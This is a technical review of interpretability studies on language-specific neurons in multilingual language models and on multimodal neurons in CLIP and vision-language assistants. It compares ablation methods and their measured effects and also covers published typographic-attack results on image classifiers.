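Ablating only feed-forward neurons in the middle layers barely affects English, but it doesn't affect the target languages much either. The large effects on knowledge questions come from ablating PLND's attention units, which are selected rows and columns of the attention matrices, and this harms English at least as much as the target languages. Removing the Spanish attention units from Vicuna's middle layers lowered Spanish accuracy from 44.3% to 25.0% and English accuracy from 57.8% to 20.4% (about chance with five options), so these units aren't specific to Spanish.

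The losses in English fit Zhao and colleagues' view that the model uses English in its middle layers to solve tasks. But removing random units from Mistral's middle layers lowered its English mathematics score by 6.8 points, while removing the selected ones lowered it by 7.8, a difference of two or three problems out of 250.

The small effect of the first layers on English also depends partly on where the researchers divided the model, because they chose the boundary that harmed Chinese reading most and English reading least. In Vicuna, removing the Chinese units from the first eight layers lowered Chinese accuracy by 10.6 points, but removing them from the first six lowered it by only 0.4. The researchers then used the eight-layer boundary for all languages, on a reading test that again included Chinese.

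### Perplexity rises but accuracy often holds

Mondal and colleagues looked for effects on tasks that require little or no writing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples and tested them in other languages, while overwriting the neurons of the test language. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Zeroing LAPE neurons in Llama raised perplexity, but accuracy on this task fell only from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu. Most other interventions also changed accuracy by a few points or less. The exceptions were in Mistral Nemo, where holding the Hindi neurons at a high value lowered accuracy by 9 points.

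The model only has to pick one of three labels, so it doesn't write any Vietnamese. In Llama 3.1, LAPE neurons are mostly in the later layers, where the model turns its result into words, so a task that requires no Vietnamese output should depend on them less. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* likewise found that suppressing language-specific SAE features in a small Llama model changed perplexity without reliably changing accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to.

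Other neurons have a clearer effect on tasks. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B after replacing the activations of its single-language neurons with averages from the other languages. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with the target language before the slash and the other languages after it.

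| Neurons | Reading questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 / 0.07 | 6.96 / 0.88 |
| Distribution method | 4.94 / −0.02 | 9.44 / 0.18 |

Ablating a language's neurons damages almost only that language, and the damage is much smaller than you would expect from the rise in perplexity. Ablating the neurons found by the distribution method raised the loss by about 1.2 nats on average, which more than triples perplexity. The same ablation removed 22% of the model's advantage over guessing on the reading test, where the intact model scored 47% and guessing gives 25%.

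### Why zero is not "off"

These studies wrote different values into the neurons. Suppose a neuron's gate averages 0.9 on Chinese and −0.1 on other languages.

- Zero removes the neuron's contribution altogether.
- The Chinese average, 0.9, keeps the neuron at its usual level for Chinese but removes all variation between tokens.
- The average on other languages, −0.1, also removes the signal that the text is Chinese.
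- The 90th percentile on Chinese holds the neuron at a level that it normally exceeds on only one token in ten.

The second and third are both "mean" interventions, but they do nearly opposite things. Mondal and colleagues used the second to try to strengthen the language, while the distribution paper used the third to remove it.

In older networks that replace every negative value with zero, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so zeroing a neuron reproduces its inactive state. In gated networks with SiLU, a gate is usually slightly negative and the neuron still contributes. For example, if the gate is −0.2 and the other branch is −3, the product is 0.6, so the neuron adds 0.6 times its output vector. Zeroing the neuron removes this contribution, so it does not reproduce the inactive state.

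Negative values can carry important information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) selected 2% of a model's neurons for the unusual distribution of their values and reversed the sign of their negative outputs, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Removing the same neurons' positive values did less harm. Reversing a sign changes a value twice as much as zeroing it, so zeroing the negative outputs might also do less harm. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron whose negative gate values strengthen the word "again" in contexts where the word is already weakly present.

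The distribution paper found the same for its English neurons, most of which have negative average gate values on English text. To switch the output from English to another language, the researchers set the English neurons to their average on other languages and the target language's neurons to their usual values. This worked 76% of the time with 68 of the negative English neurons, but only 15% with the 68 positive ones. Low gate values on English text therefore help keep the model writing English.

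Replacing activations with zeros is often more disruptive than replacing them with their averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which removed attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, says that zeros can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, while averages keep those inputs closer to normal. The model needed more of its components to perform well with zero ablation than with averages.

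The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter more than most of the results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) seem to suggest. In Llama, Mistral and three other model families, the effects of the two ablations on grammar tests had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. For mean ablation, the paper used one average over all units in all layers. That average is almost exactly zero in these models, so the two ablations were practically the same operation. In GPT-2, where the average is often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

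### What overwriting does to question answering

Mondal and colleagues' second task, extracting the answer to a question from a passage, shows how much the replacement value can matter. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after they overwrote the test language's LAPE neurons, with the F1 score for word overlap in brackets.

| Model and language | Unchanged | Zero | 10th percentile | Own average | 90th percentile |
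|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 (73.5) | 32 (69.2) | 10 (43.2) | 40 (72.9) | 31 (69.5) |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 23 (49.9) | 37 (62.8) | 40 (65.5) | 36 (65.4) |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 33 (63.2) | 33 (63.2) | 10 (62.8) | 3 (56.1) |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 13 (45.0) | 11 (41.2) | 42 (76.8) | 40 (75.0) |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 22 (51.7) | 36 (66.1) | 35 (65.9) | 37 (66.6) |
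| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 14 (53.3) | 24 (68.9) | 24 (74.0) | 0 (61.6) |

(The paper prints identical figures for zero and the 10th percentile for Chinese in Llama, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing language neurons doesn't significantly harm task performance. Their results fit this conclusion for the inference task, and for question answering with the neurons from their own selection rule. But zeroing the LAPE neurons lowers exact matches in question answering in all six rows, by 9 to 33 points.

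They also infer from the losses that language neurons carry information the model needs for the task, and that overwriting the neurons erases it. But setting a neuron to any constant erases whatever it carried about the particular question, so if the model needed that information, every constant should do harm. In the four rows for Vietnamese and Hindi, setting the neurons to their own average changes exact matches by at most 3 points, while setting them to zero lowers exact matches by 9 to 26 points. The difference must come from the value itself, which counts against the explanation.

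Chinese in Llama 3.1 gives the strongest evidence that fixing the neurons removes task information, because every fixed value lowers both exact match and F1. Even then, holding the neurons at their Chinese average cuts exact matches by 82% and F1 by only 19%. If the correct answer has four words and the model writes those four and two more, the exact match fails but F1 is 80 out of 100. In Mistral Nemo, the same intervention halves the exact matches and leaves F1 almost unchanged. Holding the neurons at their 90th percentile leaves no exact matches, with an F1 of 61.6. The model often still seems to find the right part of the passage, but the fixed values change how it words the answer or where it stops.

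Some of the percentiles may also be values that the neurons can't produce. The paper's statistics for Llama 3.1 put the average activation at about −0.26 and the 10th percentile at about −0.68, but SiLU's output can't fall below −0.28, so the statistics seem to describe the gate before SiLU. If the researchers inserted these values after SiLU, where they define the neuron, they set some neurons to negative values more than twice as large as SiLU can output. This might explain why setting neurons to the 10th percentile does so much damage in some rows.

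In the distribution paper, moving random neurons equally far did about 1% of the damage, which rules out one version of the unnatural-value objection. But that test measured loss on ordinary text and moved neurons to averages, not to percentiles. A more direct test would replace the neurons' values with those from a different Chinese passage and question. These values would be natural and would still vary from token to token, but would contain nothing about the question being asked. If accuracy still fell, the neurons would probably carry information needed for the task.

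Gurgurov and colleagues added average values to the activations instead of overwriting them, which preserves the variation. Across translation, question answering, reading and inference, most language pairs improved modestly or stayed the same. Mondal and colleagues, in contrast, found no consistent gains. But adding to almost any language's neurons improved Hindi and Urdu, so part of the gain isn't specific to the language. The models weren't fine-tuned for these tasks, so the intervention may also have helped by making them answer in the expected language.

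### CRANE: specificity as disproportionate damage

CRANE, the method of Le and Li, tests whether neurons are specific to a language by checking whether ablating them damages that language disproportionately. It finds candidate neurons with relevance propagation, which distributes the model's output backwards among the neurons according to their contributions and gives each neuron one relevance value per text. The candidates are neurons whose relevance values have high kurtosis in one language but not in others. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, and it is high when a few texts have extreme values.

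The researchers zeroed the candidates in Llama 2 7B and tested accuracy with a different benchmark for each language.

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random (as many as for Chinese) | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive. This is fair for the Vietnamese neurons, although the side effects of zeroing them are large. All three tests have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons removes the model's entire advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, two thirds of it in Chinese and half in English. The English neurons aren't selective by this measure, because zeroing them removes a larger share of the advantage in Chinese and Vietnamese than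 in English. Zeroing the Chinese neurons harms Chinese less than zeroing random neurons does.

To summarize such results, Le and Li combine two ratios:

precision = D / (D + M)

recall = D / S

Here D is the drop in the target language, M is the largest drop in any other language, and S is the original score in the target language. LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the Vietnamese neurons, D is 0.149, M is 0.106 and S is 0.372, which gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47.

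The score increases with the amount of damage as well as its selectivity. If a model performed equally well in every language, an ablation that reduced its performance to zero in all of them would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.67. That is higher than any CRANE result, even though the ablation wouldn't be selective at all.

The Vietnamese neurons look more specific in the chat version of the model, where Le and Li zeroed the same neurons without selecting them again. Vietnamese accuracy fell by 12.0 points, Chinese by 2.2 and English by 2.9. The graded answers were less clear-cut, because zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the score for Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 4.9 on the ten-point scale, but zeroing the English neurons lowered it to 3.2.

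### Languages separate where school subjects do not

A damage matrix for languages is easier to judge alongside one for something other than language. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and program code) with four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

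For each neuron, they averaged the absolute value of the product of its two branches on each kind of text, then calculated each kind's share of the total. They zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one kind of text and measured the damage, then subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

A classifier could identify a question's subject from three models' activations with more than 85% accuracy, but none of the models' 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for any subject. Ablating a subject's neurons harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as performance on the others.

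Languages and code, by contrast, did separate. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60%. Ablation raised the loss on the target text by 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, and had close to zero average effect on the other kinds of text. In the most extreme case, zeroing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese (multiplying perplexity by more than 5,000) and by 0.013 nats on English.

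These sets are large. In Mistral, 2% is about 9,200 neurons for each kind of text, whereas LAPE assigns between 61 and 1,057 neurons to each of seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, ablating just the 2,293 highest-ranked Chinese neurons in Mistral raised the loss by 6.09 nats.

The comparison also leaves out the hardest cases, pairs as close as French and Spanish or Chinese and Japanese. Armstrong and colleagues stress that the sets hardly overlap, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.003, but even two random sets of this size would have a similarity of only about 0.010. The score itself keeps the overlap low, since a neuron with a high share for Spanish can't also have a high share for Chinese.

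The contrast between languages and subjects is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers measured loss for languages but accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. In Tang and colleagues' graded answers, languages separated by a factor of only 2.2, no better than subjects do here. The difference in the neurons' shares is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how performance was measured.

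Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English text use largely different tokens, so training on each adjusts different neurons, while biology and physics questions use mostly the same English words. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't vary the training data or the script, so the neurons could still be responding to tokens rather than languages.

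Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the English neurons lowered it by 13.3 points in Llama but only 2.0 in Mistral, and in Qwen accuracy was slightly higher than with random neurons. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, and zeroing the Chinese neurons had a notable effect only in Llama, where accuracy fell by 10 points. The test had only 150 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. In Qwen, even zeroing random neurons raised accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%.

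## Neurons in CLIP that respond to both text and images

A neuron in a language model that responds to the same meaning in French and Spanish still handles only text. Responding to the same meaning in both text and pictures is a harder test, and the best-known neurons that seem to pass it are in CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021.

### Two encoders and one shared space

CLIP has an image encoder, which converts a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which converts a caption into a vector of the same length. Training on pictures and captions from the web adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption get a high cosine similarity, while mismatched pairs get a low one. To classify a picture, one compares its vector with those of captions such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and chooses the closest caption.

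CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Goh and colleagues studied the image encoder, which processes only pixels, so when they report that a neuron responds to the text "spider", they mean a picture of the written word. They regard the match between the two encoders' outputs as a less interesting kind of multimodality, because CLIP is trained to produce it. The training objective does not explicitly require the image encoder to read, but reading presumably helps it match pictures containing words to captions that repeat those words.

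Most of the examples come from the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model. A neuron in this layer is a channel with a value at each position in the image, rather than a coordinate of a feed-forward block.

### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and the regions of the world

Goh and colleagues collected the pictures from a large dataset that most activated each neuron, and rendered English words as images to see which ones it responded to. They also used feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. This can produce a muddled image if the neuron responds to several kinds of input, so they added a term to the optimization that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces, text or buildings.

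Neuron 244 in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in an older image classifier responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

For a few neurons, the researchers also sampled pictures across the whole range of activation and sorted them into categories by hand. They did this most thoroughly, with about 650 pictures, for a Donald Trump neuron, which they found in every CLIP model they examined. When the neuron's activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% of the pictures related to Trump. The neuron also fired more weakly for associates such as Mike Pence. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognizes and represents them with combinations of neurons. According to OpenAI's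 summary of the work, CLIP can also often recognize photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers found no neuron for the city.

Other neurons each respond to a region of the world. They activate on the names of its countries and cities, its typical buildings and clothing, its wildlife, and often its location on an unlabelled map. By a fairly conservative estimate, these neurons make up about 4% of the layer.

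Region neurons also respond to local scripts, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. A region neuron that is active on a page of Japanese may therefore be detecting only the script, like the possible Devanagari detectors in language models. CLIP did connect some foreign words in Latin letters with their meanings, even though its training data had been filtered for English. For example, one neuron for positive sentiment responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat".

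### How a written label causes an error

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else can make the model classify that thing as the object. This is called a typographic attack. One neuron in CLIP responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, and writing dollar signs across a picture of a dog can make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues placed the same text at eight positions on each of 1,000 pictures, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the model rated the target as the most likely of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and excluded pictures it had already assigned to that class.

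| Target class | Written text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 36.4% |

These rates are for words the researchers chose for their effectiveness. They found some by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text, and others by trying short class names until one worked. An arbitrary label would probably succeed less often.

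In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary handwriting. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, then made a second version of each with the word covered. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so accuracy below 50% means it usually chose the written word.

| Model and training data | Word covered | Word visible |
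|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14, CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Across 99 models of this type, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. Larger models were no more robust, but training data made a large difference, with the same ViT-B/16 architecture scoring from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on its dataset. Some of the robust models may be worse at reading. For instance, accuracy was 80.1% after training on the large version of the DataComp dataset and 68.4% after training on the extra-large version.

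Vision-language assistants can partly compensate. The OpenAI image encoder used in LLaVA scored 33.9% on its own. LLaVA 1.6 scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one, so the encoder must still pass on information about the object. GPT-4o scored 96.8%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that misleading text in pictures still causes problems for several recent assistants, and that intervening on their image encoders considerably improved their answers.

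### Attention heads that carry the written word

Goh and colleagues' attacks changed the input image, which affects every neuron that responds to the text, so their success rates don't show that a single neuron causes the error. Later work on CLIP models with transformer image encoders suggests that attention heads are responsible instead. These encoders cut the image into patches and add a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Attention heads copy information from the patches to the class token.

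In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify the object and the written word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low and then rose sharply in the second half. Attention blocks raised both, and feed-forward blocks tended to lower them.

A few attention heads in the second half of the layers directed an unusually large share of their attention to patches with text. Hufe and colleagues selected at most about 10% of each model's heads and zeroed what those heads added to the class token. This raised accuracy on pictures with misleading written labels by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. Making the heads attend more to the patches made the misleading labels more effective.

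*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that some late attention heads mainly carry information about written words and others mainly about objects, with many in between. Liu, Ye and colleagues made the class token ignore the patches in the heads that mainly carry word information, in five CLIP models. Average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 70.8% on one set of mislabelled objects and from 45.6% to 75.8% on another, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5% to 81.1%.

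This makes the single-neuron explanation incomplete for transformer encoders, but neurons may still play a role. Hufe and colleagues probed only the class token, so feed-forward neurons could still recognize words in the patch tokens before attention heads copy the result to the class token.

### Related and unrelated contents

The Spider-Man neuron responds to pictures and a written word that share a concept. Other neurons respond to text and images that have no such link, and some respond to a mix of related and unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron responds to waste containers and the words "trash" and "garbage", but also to necklaces.

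Several of CLIP's mixed neurons combine things whose names look alike. Goh and colleagues describe one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. They call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the concepts first overlapped in spelling and that the neuron then came to respond to other images of each. The model may have failed to distinguish the words early in training, or sharing a neuron may save space, as superposition predicts. They don't rule out coincidence, but spelling also influences the encoder more widely. The images of words that it represents most similarly to an image of the word "France" include "Paris" and "French", but also "Francis".

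It is not always clear whether the concepts a neuron responds to are related. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron in a vision-language assistant that responds to airplanes and airports in both pictures and text, and notes that these could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. (Its example of a mixed neuron responds to donuts and carrots.) One could test the aviation label on new examples, such as pilots and runways, which an aviation neuron should also respond to.

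A neuron can also respond to things that are related only through a prejudice in the training data. One CLIP neuron responds to the words "Terrorism" and "Attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". This association reflects how the model represents the words and isn't evidence that they share a concept.

### Second-order effects

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, looked for feed-forward neurons that each represent unrelated concepts in a transformer-based CLIP model. They examined what each neuron contributes to the image's final vector, rather than what activates it.

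The two usual measures work badly here. A neuron's direct contribution to the final vector is negligible. Ablating it also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and others make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the part of a neuron's influence that passes through exactly one later attention head on its way to the output:

φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) aᵢ(I) PWw

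The sum runs over every later head and every token i of picture I. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, and aᵢ is the class token's attention to token i in that head. The remaining factors don't depend on the picture. The vector w is the neuron's output, W is the head's matrix for copying information, and P converts the result into the space that pictures and captions share.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on one patch and 1 on another, and a head gives these patches attention weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The neuron's contribution through that head is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 times the fixed vector PWw. Adding the contributions through all later heads gives the second-order effect.

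In the study's main model, which has 12 layers, neurons in layers 8 to 10 had the largest effects. Replacing the second-order effects of all layer-9 neurons with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations instead lowered it only to 52.3%, because later layers could compensate. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

Although a neuron acts through many heads, its effect mostly follows one direction, r, with a strength that depends on the picture. Using only this direction for every neuron in a layer hardly changed accuracy. Because r lies in the shared space, one can approximate it as a weighted sum of word vectors:

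r ≈ γ₁M(t₁) + γ₂M(t₂) + …

Here M(t) is the text encoder's vector for word t, and γ is its weight, which can be negative. An algorithm picks the words one at a time from the 30,000 most common in English, choosing the one that best matches what the previous words left unexplained. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the first four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats.

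The word list alone is weak evidence that a neuron is mixed, because Gandelsman and colleagues used up to 128 words per neuron, and a list that long could approximate many arbitrary directions. The pictures are better evidence, and so is a test of whether the words predict mistakes.

### Predicting mistakes from unrelated words

If the same neurons push a picture towards "deer" and towards an unrelated word, adding the object that word names to a picture of a dog should make CLIP more likely to classify it as a deer. To find such words, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted one class's vector from the other's and selected the 100 neurons most aligned with the difference. They added up each word's weights in these neurons, counting the more aligned neurons more heavily, and kept the 25 words with the highest totals.

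A language model then wrote descriptions of scenes that contained the correct object and some of these words but not the wrong object, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed pictures that showed the wrong object or lacked the correct one. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs. For comparison, the researchers also tested words from random neurons and, separately, words whose vectors were closest to the difference between the classes.

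| Correct → wrong class | Selected neurons | Closest words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The neurons' words predict errors better than either comparison, although for birds and frogs the advantage over the closest words is within the variation between runs. CLIP still classified more than three quarters of the pictures correctly in every case. The test shows that unrelated contents in neurons can cause mistakes, but because it combines 100 neurons, it does not show that a particular neuron mixes two particular things.

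### How many neurons are mixed

Goh and colleagues classified 50 neurons by hand and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the polysemantic share runs from about 7% to 29%. But Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that every neuron corresponds to several concepts. They studied earlier layers of a different architecture, and a list of 128 words will reveal more secondary concepts than a person looking at pictures will find.

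More recent studies mostly measure how varied each neuron's top pictures are. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) took the ten pictures to which each neuron contributed most and measured how widely the pictures' vectors spread. They did the same for each combination of a neuron and an attention head in the final layer. For example, one combination involving a butterfly neuron responds mainly to butterflies on clothing. Many more combinations than neurons had tightly clustered pictures, but there are dozens of combinations for every neuron, so the count doesn't show that a larger share of combinations are consistent. Some combinations still had visibly mixed pictures.

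A single direction also captures less of a neuron's effect in this architecture. Keeping only one direction per neuron lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while keeping one per combination did not reduce accuracy.

*CoE* (2025) found more polysemanticity in the image encoder of a CLIP ResNet-50 than in a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. But it tested both models on ImageNet pictures, which may represent CLIP's concepts poorly. CLIP's neurons also have to cover far more concepts.

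*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) grouped the image patches that most strongly activated neurons in a vision network. Most neurons with high polysemanticity scores had two or three groups. This doesn't show how common mixed neurons are, because the analysis covered only high-scoring neurons and its method for choosing the number of groups always gives at least two.

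Measuring the spread of pictures can also mislead for multimodal neurons. Liu and colleagues found that units for written text respond to pictures with little in common except the writing. Such a unit has a consistent function but a wide spread, so the measure could classify it as mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared automatic measures with people's judgements of example pictures and found that its own measure agreed well with those judgements. This confirms that the measure can detect when a set of pictures looks mixed, but not that the pictures represent everything the neuron does.

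### What the strongest examples leave out

A neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one if we look only at the examples that activate it most. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 10 on pictures of yachts and 7 on pictures of cars, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Among 50 pictures of yachts and 50 of cars, the ten that activate it most will almost certainly all show yachts, although the neuron also responds strongly to cars.

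The pictures that activate a neuron most strongly may not show everything it responds to. When Gandelsman and colleagues extended their lists from the top 10 pictures to the top 50, more concepts appeared. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures for a neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people and seemed to depend on ethnicity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts also tended to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation in a Llama language model.

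Weak responses may matter less to the output, however. Accuracy hardly changed when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a neuron's second-order effects with their average on all but the most affected pictures. The top examples therefore cover the cases where a neuron has the most influence, provided there are enough of them. A neuron can have a significant effect on nearly 2% of pictures, so the top ten out of 5,000, or 0.2%, are too few.

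## Neurons in vision-language assistants, by modality and by visual domain

A vision-language assistant such as LLaVA takes a picture and a question and answers in text. CLIP encodes pictures and captions separately, but an assistant sends the picture and the question through one language model, so the same neuron can be active on a patch of a photograph and on a word. Some researchers have looked for neurons that link what a picture shows to the words that describe it. Others have looked for neurons that are specialized for images or text, or for one kind of picture, such as medical scans.

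As in Gemma 3, a vision encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, and a projector adapts them to the language model. LLaVA's projector is a small network that processes each patch separately, and LLaVA 1.5 turns a picture into 576 tokens. InstructBLIP, another assistant, uses a larger projector called a Q-Former, which takes the question into account and condenses the picture into 32 tokens. The language model receives image tokens and text tokens as one sequence.

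### Where pictures become words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, a vision encoder trained only on images. A single linear projector between them was trained on captioned images while both stayed frozen.

The researchers first checked whether the projector already turns image patches into words. They looked up the five vocabulary entries nearest to each projected patch, then used CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity CLIP computes between a picture and a text, to measure how well these words fit the picture. The words scored 19.2, the same as words near random vectors, while nouns that people had used to describe the pictures scored 27.9. The translation into words therefore seems to happen inside the language model.

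To find the neurons responsible, they calculated an attribution score for each neuron:

g = Z × ∂y/∂Z

Here Z is the neuron's value at the last image patch, and y is the logit of a noun in the caption, the number the model converts into that noun's probability. The derivative estimates how much y changes when Z changes slightly. If Z is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6, so removing the neuron should lower the noun's logit by roughly 0.6.

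They then listed the words that each neuron's output vector makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 is active on horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons had lists of mostly English words. These lists scored 23.4 for how well they fit the pictures, close to the 23.6 for the model's own captions, but lists paired with the wrong pictures still scored 21.7.

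Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. But the researchers had selected the high-scoring neurons for their estimated influence on that noun, so the experiment doesn't show whether these neurons respond to a horse in the picture or raise the probability of "horse" in any context. Ablating them while GPT-J completes a text about horses, with no picture, would distinguish these possibilities.

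The study did not test the neurons on text input either. Its "multimodal" neurons respond to a picture and promote a word, which is a weaker property than responding to both the picture and the word. GPT-J was trained only on text, so the neurons must have had some function in text before the model received any pictures, probably a related one.

### Neurons that write the noun

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, measured contributions at a different point, the last token before the model writes the noun:

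s = a × (w · v)

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its output vector, and v is the vector the model uses to calculate the noun's logit. If a is 3 and w · v is 0.4, the neuron adds 1.2 to the logit. Unlike the attribution score, this score ignores the neuron's effects through later layers. That probably explains why Pan and colleagues found their neurons mostly in the higher layers, while Schwettmann and colleagues found theirs mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

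Given a photograph of a snowy church, the top neuron in LLaVA promotes the English words "church" and "churches" and the German "Kirche", and one in InstructBLIP also promotes the beginning of the Russian word for church. For the same photograph, the attribution method selected neurons that promote unrelated words.

The better match, which Pan and colleagues took as evidence for their method, largely follows from the formula. A neuron gets a high score for "church" only if its output vector promotes "church", so related words are likely to be at the top of its list. The same problem affects their test of whether the neurons depend on where things are in the picture. Shuffling the image tokens changed the selection little, but the comparison used only nouns that the model wrote both before and after shuffling. The model may use the same neurons to write "church" in both cases, whatever they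 reveal about how it processes the picture.

The editing experiment is better evidence that the neurons influence the output. For each top neuron of a source noun, Pan and colleagues adjusted the output vector until it favoured a target noun, with a penalty for large changes. Both assistants originally described a white cat sleeping in a tree, and after the edit they described a white monkey instead. InstructBLIP could also be made to describe a white clock sleeping there. After LLaVA was edited on one picture of a bird to write "horse", it also wrote "horse" for another bird, but its description of a river stayed the same.

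These are individual examples without a success rate. The method handles only nouns and represents each by its first token. The sleeping clock suggests that the edit replaces a word late in the process without changing the model's representation of a sleeping animal.

### Whether a name and a photograph reach the same neurons

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* that editing methods that successfully changed an assistant's answer to a question with a picture often left the old answer in place for a question in text alone. If the assistant stored a fact about a person in multimodal neurons, an edit made with a photograph should also change the answer when the question gives only the person's name.

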